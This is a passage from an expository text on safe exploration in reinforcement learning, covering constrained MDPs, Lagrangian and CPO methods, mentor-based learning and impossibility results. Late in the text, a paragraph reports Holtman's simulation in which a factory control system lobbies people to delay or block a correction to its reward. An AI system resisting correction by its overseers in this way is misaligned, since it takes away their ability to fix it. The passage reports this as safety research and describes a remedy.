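Here θ is a *solution*, which in reinforcement learning means a policy. Θ is the set of policies the algorithm may choose from, and f scores each one. A user who wants to rule out harm has to either remove the harmful policies from Θ, which requires knowing which ones are harmful, or build a penalty into f, which brings back the problem of choosing λ.

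Thomas and colleagues place the constraint on the learning algorithm instead. They treat the algorithm as a function a that takes data D and returns a policy a(D). Let g(θ) be a measure of bad behaviour that is positive when policy θ is unacceptable. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability in this formula concerns only the data, which could have turned out differently. A given policy is either acceptable or not, so it makes no sense to ask for the probability that it is acceptable. Suppose the workshop robot's wheels happened not to slip on any of its recorded trips along the open edge. An algorithm that treated those records as representative would return a policy that uses the edge route. The formula requires that, over all the sets of records the robot might have produced, the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ.

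This is a property of the algorithm a, so the designer must establish it before anyone has collected any data. The user later chooses δ and defines bad behaviour. In the reinforcement learning version, she could score each episode −1 if the bad behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise. If the bad behaviour is a fall, she has to be able to recognize one, but she does not need to know which policies lead to falls.

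A designer who wants to satisfy the formula has to allow for the algorithm's search through many policies as well as for the evidence about each one. It isn't enough for the algorithm to return any policy that the data show to be safe with 99% confidence. Suppose 200 of the policies are unsafe, and each has a 1% chance of looking safe in the data. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one unsafe policy looks safe is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The algorithm may well pick such a policy, since the dangerous route is often the fastest.

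The 2019 paper describes the change as moving the burden from the user to the designer, while the 2017 version also describes moving it to "the algorithm itself". These descriptions are compatible because the designer does the proof in advance and the algorithm analyses the data when it runs.

The result has two limits that matter for safety during learning. Thomas and colleagues work with algorithms that receive all their data at once, from a policy already in use. Their guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returns, whereas a robot that learns as it moves needs a guarantee for every policy it uses along the way. They also exclude harms the user never considered, so the user, rather than the algorithm's designer, still has to decide what counts as harm.

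### Objections and replies

One objection is that a robot could make all its mistakes in a good enough simulator. Amodei and colleagues agree that simulation reduces the danger, but they think some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. They suggest letting a system learn about dangers in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world, which would still require a safe learning algorithm. However, the objection succeeds where the simulator is accurate and the finished policy never changes after release, and an ordinary learning algorithm is then good enough.

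A harder objection is that a simple rule outside the learner is easier to verify than the learner. On a platform with 100 squares and four moves, an engineer can test an override in all 400 combinations, and the result holds whatever the robot learns later. She can't test a large neural network this exhaustively. Recent robotics practice supports this objection. AutoSERL uses geometric rules that need no learning to keep its arm near a safe path, and Lin and colleagues retain a human override as a safety layer outside their automatic system.

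One reply is that a designer can put a small, checkable component inside the learning algorithm. For example, the safety guarantee of Thomas and colleagues depends on a final statistical test and holds no matter how the algorithm produced the policy. An engineer then has to verify the test and its assumptions, but not the network. An external override is still easier to verify, because it needs only a correct description of the danger, while the test needs reliable data. The external rule is therefore better for a short list of known hazards. The algorithm is better when the list would be long or the boundary of the danger is uncertain, and an experimenter can also use both.

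Critics also say that separate safety limits only shift the burden to whoever writes them. If that person forgets something, the algorithm will follow an inadequate limit. Ray and colleagues describe this objection as a suspicion that the limits only move around the problem of *alignment*, which is getting a system to behave as its user intends. They answer that the methods researchers use to learn a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another.

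The conjecture is plausible for a few grave harms, but less so for the many small ones that people avoid through common sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers a robot that knocks over a vase because nobody mentioned the vase. Its designer can add a penalty for that, but a building contains a huge number of things the robot should leave alone. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021) makes a similar point with a robot learning to place a cup of water on a table, and recommends that people keep giving feedback instead of relying on fixed constraints. Shifting the burden to the algorithm makes the user's work easier, because describing a harm takes less skill than predicting which policies will cause it, but the user can still get the description wrong.

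Caution can also make a system less useful. The same 2021 paper reports that safety and task performance sometimes conflict, especially when the robot must respect constraints during training. Ray and colleagues warn that if the penalty for danger is too severe, the system may fail to learn anything. For example, a robot could avoid falling by never leaving its starting square, but it would never deliver a part. Likewise, the framework of Thomas and colleagues allows an algorithm to answer that it has found no solution, and one that always gave this answer would meet every safety constraint. They also acknowledge that statistical bounds valid for any kind of data tend to be overly conservative, so an algorithm may need an impractical amount of data before it can recommend anything.

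The proposed remedy is to keep using the existing policy until the algorithm has enough evidence for a better one. This works for a medical treatment that doctors already prescribe, but not for a new task with no acceptable policy. Ordinary exploration also loses time to accidents. If repairs after each fall take half an hour and caution lengthens training from two hours to four, the cautious algorithm is quicker overall once it prevents more than four falls. Training time is a minor consideration where a fall could injure someone.

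The last worry is that an operator who almost never has to intervene may stop paying attention, and then a safer algorithm can lead to more accidents. Suppose a robot starts to leave the platform 100 times during training, and an alert operator stops it 95 times, so it falls five times. With a new algorithm, the robot starts to leave ten times, but the operator has so little to do that she stops it only four times, and it falls six times.

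The effect is limited because the robot cannot fall more often than it tries to leave the platform. If the algorithm allowed only three attempts, training would be safer than before even if the operator caught none of them. An experimenter who wants to rely on the algorithm should therefore compare its number of violations without human help to the earlier number with help, and treat any falls the operator prevents as additional safety.

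### Where the law puts the duty

The European Union's AI Act places duties on people and organisations that an algorithm cannot take over. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, though other EU law still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

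The exemption therefore covers training the workshop robot in a simulator or a closed laboratory, but not testing the unfinished robot in a customer's workshop or letting it keep learning after its release. Whether the Act then imposes strict requirements depends on how it classifies the robot. For real-world tests of high-risk systems, Article 60 leaves the provider liable under existing liability law for any damage the test causes. A proof about the learning algorithm might help the provider show that it had taken care, but the provider would still be liable for the broken foot.

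## What an algorithm must be told before it can learn safely

Any proof that an algorithm learns safely has to assume something about the environment it learns in. A short argument about two ramps shows why.

Suppose the workshop robot has to take a part from the platform down to the floor, and there is one ramp on the left and another on the right. One ramp reaches the floor, but the other ends in mid-air, and a robot that drives down it falls and breaks beyond repair. The ramps look alike to the robot's sensors, and nobody has told the algorithm which one is safe. So there are two possible workshops, one with the bad ramp on the left and one with it on the right, and the robot observes exactly the same things in both until it tries a ramp.

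Let p be the probability that the robot tries the left ramp first, and q the probability that it tries the right ramp first. The robot's observations are the same in both workshops, so p and q are too. The robot falls with probability at least p if the left ramp is bad, and at least q if the right ramp is bad. If the algorithm always tries a ramp, then p + q = 1, so p or q is at least ½, and the robot falls at least half the time in one of the workshops. An algorithm that never tries a ramp is safe in both workshops, but it never learns which ramp works and never delivers a part.

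A compromise between the two does not help. If the left ramp is bad, the robot can deliver only if it tries the right ramp first, which it does with probability q. In the other workshop, where the right ramp is bad, it falls with the same probability q. So an algorithm that keeps the chance of a fall to 1% in both workshops can deliver at most 1% of the time in either. Faster computers and longer training would not change this, because the only way to tell the ramps apart is to try one, which may destroy the robot.

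Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They sort the assumptions that avoid it into three groups: every error is recoverable, the algorithm has prior knowledge, or it can get outside help.

### Why trying everything ends badly

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even a patient algorithm faces much the same problem in richer worlds as it does with the two ramps. The paper concerns algorithms that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, they eventually do as well as possible from the position they have reached. This is a weak requirement. Even a robot lying broken on the floor meets it, because no policy could get more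 reward from there.

Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings the reward ever closer to the maximum and keeps it there. Under this assumption, for any event, such as the destruction of the robot, it holds with probability 1 that either the event happens or the algorithm at some point permanently loses any recognizable opportunity to cause it. The paper's title calls these outcomes "killed" and "incapacitated".

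The proof starts with an algorithm that gives up some behaviour, such as driving at full speed towards the edge, after n attempts. Some possible environment matches everything the algorithm has seen but gives the maximum reward for ever after attempt n + 1. The algorithm would do badly there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal algorithm must therefore keep trying every behaviour for as long as the opportunity recurs. If every attempt carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving them all shrinks towards zero, as it does for the ε-greedy robot beside the edge.

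The theorem applies to an infinite run and does not predict when the accident will happen. Incapacitation can also be harmless, as when a permanent rail keeps a robot from falling. The most important limit is that the theorem covers only algorithms that treat every computable environment as possible. A designer can remove the reason to try driving off the edge by ruling out environments where doing so brings endless reward, but that means giving the algorithm prior knowledge.

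Cohen and colleagues show how prior knowledge can end exploration. One option gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Another gives no reward at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time, and the algorithm starts with a 50% probability that it never will. At the first step, trying the uncertain option has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe one, so exploring is worthwhile. After a failed try at step 100, the algorithm's probability that the option will never give a reward is about 99%, and another try is not worth the lost reward. The algorithm stops exploring for good, and in some worlds it misses the better option.

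### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the algorithm its prior knowledge as a *belief*, a probability for each way the environment might behave. The algorithm must then keep the robot able to return home as it explores. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when the experimenter recalls the robot at a random moment, there is a return policy that would bring it home with a probability of at least 0.98. For a robot helicopter, this means being able to land safely whenever the experiment ends.

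The same return policy must work in every environment in the belief. For example, suppose the robot can drop to a lower deck from which two ramps lead back up, one sound and one broken. It knows that a way back exists but not which ramp to take, so dropping down is unsafe.

Averaging the possible environments into a single model hides this kind of danger. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always jammed, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a robot that keeps trying seems certain to get through eventually. But there is a 50% chance that the gate is jammed and the robot will never get through.

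Listing the safe states is not always enough either. If each crossing of a plank carries a 1% risk of a fall, a policy that crosses once meets a required safety level of 0.98, but one that crosses the same plank 200 times has only about a 13% chance of never falling. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions.

Checking a policy against this definition is hard even when the belief is correct. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that the computing time of every known method that solves all cases can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. They translate a standard logic puzzle into a map whose passages are open or closed depending on which statements are true. A way home exists in at least one version of the map exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for safety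 would also solve such puzzles quickly.

They therefore use a stricter requirement that a computer can check. It uses the averaged model and subtracts a penalty at each step for uncertainty about where the move leads. Any policy that meets the requirement is provably safe under the belief, but some safe policies don't meet it. In one small test, the method overestimated the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

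The larger test simulated a rover on an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. Its prior knowledge was a height map made from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps:

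| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the height map) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even with a safety level of 0.98, it learned more than twice as much because it stayed free to move. Applying the same level to the averaged model worked no better than ordinary exploration. At a level of 1.0, the rover could not explore safely. These results come from one simulated area, but they show that caution can speed up learning when nobody can rescue the robot.

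### When some accidents are acceptable

If someone can lift the robot back onto the platform and repair it, the robot can learn from its first fall which ramp is bad and never use it again. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) calculates how many unsafe trials this kind of learning takes. The algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions and observes whether the result was safe. Each action has a fixed probability of failing, regardless of what happened in earlier trials.

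If only flawless actions are acceptable, the algorithm can drop an action the first time it fails, so each bad action causes only one accident. An action that fails with probability f then lasts for at most 1/f trials on average, which is 10 trials if f is 0.1 and 100 if f is 0.01.

Few real actions are flawless, so Castellano and colleagues also give a statistical test that tolerates some failures. Suppose the experimenter wants to keep actions that succeed at least 95% of the time and drop those that succeed 90% of the time or less. After each trial, the algorithm calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 90% success rate than at a 95% rate. It drops the action once this ratio reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 20, it drops an action after 6 failures in 20 trials or 12 in 100.

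Given enough exploration, this test removes every action at or below 90% after a finite number of trials on average. It may also remove a good action, with a probability of at most 1 in 20. A higher threshold would keep more good actions but leave the bad ones in use for longer. Actions between 90% and 95% may be kept or removed. If the algorithm must find the single best action, the number of trials it spends on inferior actions grows without limit.

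None of this contradicts the proof about the ramps. Castellano and colleagues limit the number of unsafe trials, not the harm each one does, and in their setting no trial can prevent the next. This approach is reasonable when the harm is a scuffed crate, but a robot that could land on someone needs knowledge that does not come from its own accidents.

### Asking a mentor

A robot at the top of the two ramps could ask someone which one to take. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the algorithm has a *mentor*, a supervisor with her own way of doing the task. At each step the algorithm observes its situation and either acts or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows it the action she would take in that situation. The algorithm can't ask whether some other action would be safe, or what to do in a different situation. It receives no reward or cost, so the mentor's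 answers are its only feedback.

Showing an action may be easier than blocking one, which the overseers of the Atari games had to do. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take a very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complex and unfamiliar, even if she would not recognize the danger. They consider blocking better when people can reliably recognize danger, because it interferes less with a system that otherwise works.

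The theory bounds the extra risk of using the algorithm instead of the mentor. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run without one. The *regret* is the mentor's chance minus the algorithm's. As the planned run gets longer, the expected regret should approach zero and the algorithm should ask the mentor for help at a shrinking share of steps.

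Access to a mentor is not enough for an algorithm to learn safely. Suppose a robot travels along a corridor divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the robot identify it in the next. Over a million steps, a robot that has asked the mentor in only a few sections guesses wrong about 500,000 times. If each wrong guess has, on average, a 0.000025 chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving is about four in a million, although the mentor would certainly have survived. The paper proves that for every algorithm that asks at a shrinking share of steps, there are cases like this in which its regret approaches 1.

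Two further assumptions rule such cases out. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Her answers must also carry over between similar situations, a condition called *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in x, and L is a fixed number. If x′ is close to x, doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ adds little risk.

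The algorithm uses each assumption in turn. It keeps a weight for every candidate policy, asks for help at random steps, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits how often it acts differently from the mentor. Before it acts, it also looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action it plans to take, and asks for help if it finds none. This limits the risk any one mistake can add. The algorithm sets a stricter standard of similarity for a longer planned run, so the total risk can fall even though there are more steps.

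The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, with a bound of roughly T raised to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, a run of a million steps would take about 100,000 questions with one measurement and about 720,000 with ten. The bound on the extra risk also weakens as n grows, and with ten measurements, making the run a million times longer would only about halve it. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so for real robots the result proves that the approach can work in principle but does not estimate how many questions people would have to answer.

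Plaut and colleagues later extended the result to systems that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where some states are impossible to leave and nobody resets the system. They compare the total rewards that the algorithm and the mentor would earn from the same start, each following its own path, so a robot that has driven off the edge gets no credit for acting as well as it can from the floor. The average shortfall per step still shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the algorithm asks a question. In their version of the catastrophe problem, the exponent for questions falls to (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). By the same rough count, the algorithm would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one measurement, but still about 530,000 with ten.

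Both results depend on recognizing unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues use the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry similar risks. If danger jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure of similarity based only on width would fail. The algorithm only needs a way to find the distance to its nearest relevant past case, not a formula for similarity, but they concede that even this is far from trivial. A robot could treat two photographs of ramps as almost identical even though a few dark pixels in one show that the end of the ramp is missing.

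The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is, since an algorithm that matches a careless operator will be about as careless as she is. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, it may be better not to use a learning system for that task.

An algorithm can sometimes do better than its mentor at the task. Cohen and colleagues designed one, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to the mentor and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. They tested a simplified version on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee on average earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal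 algorithms, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, so Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on its own best estimate and that estimate is wrong.

### What each kind of knowledge allows

Experimenters can supply prior knowledge in several forms, and each supports a different promise.

| What the algorithm receives | What it can promise | Where the promise fails |
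|---|---|---|
| A safe starting state or policy | It can stay there, or keep using that policy, without a violation | It knows nothing about untried actions |
| A safe start and a bound on how fast danger can change | States or settings close enough to the tested ones are safe | Danger rises faster than the bound allows |
| A model, or probabilities for several models | It will take only routes from which it can return with a chosen probability | The real environment differs from every model |
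| A backup policy | It will try an uncertain action only if the backup can take over afterwards | The action leads somewhere the backup cannot handle |
| Demonstrations | It can stay close to behaviour that a person has already carried out safely | It meets a situation that nobody demonstrated |
| A mentor | It will be almost as safe as the mentor and ask less and less often | The mentor is careless, or similar-looking situations differ in danger |
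| Resets, and a signal after each accident | It will make a limited number of unsafe trials | Nobody can repair the harm |

A safe start by itself does not solve the ramp problem, because the robot is already safe at the top and has no evidence about either way down. A bound on how much danger can change between squares lets it infer that some unvisited squares are safe. Suppose a danger reading must stay at or below zero, is −0.6 on the robot's present square and can rise by at most 0.2 per square. Every square within three moves must then be safe, so the robot does not need to visit them to find out. A ramp that ends in mid-air violates such a bound unless the reading begins to rise well before the end, as it would if it were based on the measured distance to the drop.

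If an operator always takes the right-hand ramp, a robot learning from her demonstrations can copy her, but it cannot tell whether she avoids the left-hand ramp because it is dangerous or because it is slower. The robot is safe only while it does roughly what she did, and it may never find a better route.

Many algorithms need several of these inputs at once. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* describes two that stay within a safety limit that is unknown at the start. Both need an initial policy that meets the limit with some margin, periodic resets, and feedback on how much each action counts toward the limit. In the workshop, somebody would have to write the policy, reset the robot and install a sensor to measure the danger.

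False knowledge can be worse than none. If the experimenter's plan of the workshop swaps the ramps, an algorithm that relies on it will drive off the bad ramp every time, whereas one with no plan might have stayed at the top. Some inputs are also easier to check than others. It is easy to see that a robot in the middle of the platform is safe, but confirming a bound on how fast danger can change requires knowledge of places the robot has not yet visited.

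### Where the safety limit comes from

Besides this knowledge of how the world behaves, the algorithm needs to know which outcomes count as harm. In most of the methods above, the user or experimenter specifies this by writing the safety limit. A mentor doesn't need to write one, because her choices already take account of the harms she cares about.

A written limit may leave out a harm, as with the vase that nobody mentioned. A better proof about falls would not keep the robot out of a doorway where people walk. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, expects the first version of any such specification to contain loopholes. He is writing about a hypothetical system with general intelligence, but the workshop robot's limit has the same weakness. People can fix a loophole once they find it, although he warns that they may not always survive finding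 it. Fixing loopholes after they are found therefore works better for harms that start small, such as scuffed crates, than for harms that start with an injury.

A system that plans far enough ahead may also learn to obstruct the correction. Holtman simulated a car factory whose control system received more reward for making petrol cars than electric ones. People would reverse that preference after the system's sixth action unless it diverted some of its resources to lobbying them. An ordinary reward-maximizing system lobbied to delay the change, and with enough influence it prevented the change altogether. Holtman then added a reward term that exactly offset whatever the system expected to lose through the change. With this term, the system did not lobby at any of the eight levels of influence he tried, though somebody still has to notice the loophole before correcting it. The simulation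 included only one way to interfere, and Holtman lists others that remain open, such as taking apart the input terminal for spare parts.

A user who can't write a limit may still recognize a dangerous attempt when she sees one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn both the cost and its bound from such judgements. A person looks at records of two attempts, says which she prefers, and labels each as safe or unsafe. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which in this case assumes that

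P(the person prefers attempt 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned costs of the two attempts. Training adjusts the costs until these probabilities fit her answers. Each label counts as a comparison with an imaginary attempt that lies exactly on the limit.

Comparisons reveal the order of the costs but not their size, and a limit on average cost depends on size. Suppose the average may not exceed 5. Nine attempts cost 1 each, and in the tenth the robot hits a rack, loses track of its position and keeps hitting things, for a cost of 60. The true average is 6.9, above the limit. A model that gives the tenth attempt a cost of 8 puts all ten in the right order and labels every one correctly, but its average is 1.7, well within the limit. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs often include rare, very large values like this, because one accident tends to lead to others,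 and that the standard model therefore underestimates danger.

To correct this, Li and colleagues add a margin, which they call a dead zone, so that training pushes the learned cost of an unsafe attempt well above the limit, not just over it. They prove that, from the same starting point, the margin gives unsafe attempts higher learned costs than the standard method does. They also report better safety and more reward than competing methods on benchmark tasks. The proof shows that the margin shifts the costs in the right direction, but not how large the margin should be. If it is too small, some danger is still underestimated, and if it is too large, the robot becomes needlessly cautious.

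Like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, a limit learned this way needs examples of the harm. Li and colleagues first train the cost on comparisons collected in advance, which could come from a simulator or old accident records, then refine it with new judgements while the policy is learning. During this refinement, the robot is already acting on a limit that may still be wrong, and it can try a new kind of harmful action before anyone has labelled it.

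## Writing the safety limit into the learning objective

The most common way for an algorithm to use a safety limit while it learns is to make the limit part of the mathematical problem it solves. These algorithms often end up with a policy that meets the limit, but many break it during training because they learn how heavily to penalize violations from the ones that occur.

### A reward to maximize and a cost to limit

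Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of where each action leads from each state. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a bound d. Let J_R(π) be the average total reward under policy π, and J_C(π) the average total cost. The algorithm has to find the policy π that

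maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Since d bounds only an average, this is the weakest of the three safety limits, but Ray and colleagues proposed it as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration. They prefer a bound to a fixed penalty partly because most safety requirements have a point beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. They acknowledge that the formula defines which policies are acceptable but not how an algorithm can keep to them while it searches for the best one.

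Suppose the platform robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and incurs a cost of 1 for each fall, and the limit is one fall per 100 trips. Over 100 trips, J_R is the number of deliveries, J_C is the number of falls, and d is 1.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* combines reward and cost into one score:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is zero or positive and sets how much harm lowers the score. When λ is 0.5, each fall lowers the score half as much as a delivery raises it. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes L while adjusting λ to minimize L.

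This solves the original problem because each policy is judged by its score at the least favourable value of λ. If a policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive, so increasing λ lowers the score without bound. If a policy meets the limit, J_C − d is zero or negative, so the lowest possible score is J_R, reached when λ is zero. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

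In practice the algorithm changes λ a little at a time. When λ rises by one unit, L falls by J_C − d, so the way to lower L is to move λ in the direction of J_C − d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

η is the step size, and the maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward falls. Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at zero, and the algorithm updates the policy and λ after every 100 trips.

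| Batch of 100 trips | λ during the batch | Falls | Falls above the limit | λ after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The policy in the last batch meets the limit, but the robot fell 13 times over the 400 training trips, and the limit allowed four. Testing only that last policy would make the training look successful. The robot made the first 100 trips with no penalty for falling, because the algorithm raises the penalty only after it has counted the falls.

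The update rule determines how much harm this takes. Each fall above the limit raises λ by 0.1, so λ can climb from 0 to 0.9 only if the robot exceeds the limit by nine falls in total, however they are spread over the batches. Batches below the limit lower λ, and it then takes further falls to raise it again. Tripling η to 0.3 would reduce the nine falls to three, but λ would then react more strongly to chance. A policy that averages exactly one fall in 100 trips has two or more in about 26% of batches, and λ rises after each of these even though the policy meets the limit. A policy that falls three times as often as allowed has one fall or none in about 19% of batches, and λ then stays the same or drops when it should rise.

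Starting with a high λ avoids the unpenalized first batch but can reduce reward. When Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, started λ at 1,000 in their two simplest tasks, the system kept to the limit but could earn substantially less reward. The right penalty can also change during training. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot with λ starting at zero, it roughly met its limit until about the 350th update. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than λ could adjust.

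Setting d to zero does not prevent all violations. It means the update can never lower λ, so every fall permanently increases the penalty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that with a limit close to zero, the system often either fails to improve or still exceeds the limit. They attribute this to the length of the episodes, because a total cost over thousands of steps gives little indication of which actions to avoid.

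Even with a reasonable limit, the cost tends to swing above and below it. The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already coming down. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ may be too high, which makes the robot overcautious. Then λ drops too far and the robot starts to fall again.

Control engineers commonly correct swings like these with a PID controller, which here sets the penalty based on the accumulated excess, the present excess and how fast the cost is changing. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that this small modification made Lagrangian training significantly more stable. In the platform example, giving the present excess a weight of 0.1 would raise the penalty after the first batch from 0.5 to 1.0, but the six falls in that batch would already have happened.

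### Limiting each change of policy

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to prevent violations. Before each update, it predicts the cost of the candidate policies and picks the best one whose predicted cost is within the limit. It calculates the penalty from scratch each time, so the penalty does not have to build up from past harm. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to guarantee that every policy during training nearly meets the limit.

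The prediction relies on the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a). This is the extra cost to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and afterwards goes back to its current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. CPO predicts

J_C(new) ≈ J_C(current) + average of A_C(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where γ gives later costs less weight, just as it does for later rewards. The average covers the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there.

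Suppose the current policy keeps the robot three squares from the open edge. One move towards the edge adds almost no cost if the robot then returns to the current policy and moves away. A new policy might make that move on every row and take the robot over the edge, but the prediction is calculated as if the robot returned to the current policy after each move. The prediction also uses no data from the squares along the edge, because the robot never goes there under the current policy.

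CPO therefore considers only policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by the *KL divergence*, a number that is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The policies whose average divergence from the current one is at most δ form the *trust region*. If CPO finds a policy in this region whose predicted cost is within the limit, the true cost satisfies

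J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The possible excess shrinks as δ shrinks.

With the settings Achiam and colleagues used, however, the guarantee is very loose. For γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the possible excess is about 5,600 times ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total weighted cost of an episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200. With d at 10, the bound passes 200 once ε reaches about 0.034, and above that it places no further limit on the cost. To hold the excess to 1 when ε is 0.1, δ would have to be about 0.00000003, roughly 300,000 times smaller than the value in the experiments. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably meets the limit exactly, but rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical.

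The working version of CPO adds further errors because it replaces the predicted cost with a straight-line approximation and estimates all the quantities from a sample of episodes. The updated policy can therefore break the limit even when the exact calculation would not allow it. As a safeguard, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost if no nearby policy seems to meet the limit. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also trained a network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added it to the cost as a safety margin.

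In the simulations, robots had to run around a circle without leaving a strip narrower than the circle, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and kept it there, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot the limit. Fixed penalties did worse. For the four-legged robot on the circle, a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, and a penalty of 5 kept the robot from learning to earn any reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO, starting from the same trust region.

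### Results on Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on the harder tasks of Safety Gym. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Depending on the task, it must stay out of danger zones and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The robot is a simple vehicle, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged walker named Doggo. The three tasks, three robots and two levels of clutter give 18 combinations. The layout changes with every episode, so the system cannot memorize one safe route.

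The limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe contact per episode of 1,000 steps. Training took 10 million steps for the two vehicles and 100 million for Doggo. A vehicle could therefore meet the limit in every episode and still take 250,000 unsafe steps during training.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost, and with Lagrangian versions of both. They scaled the results so that PPO scores 1 on each measure:

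| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Average cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian versions ended close to the limit, while CPO stayed well above it. This was the opposite of the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors, which mattered more on these harder tasks. They had also left out the network that predicts danger, so CPO ran without part of its safety margin.

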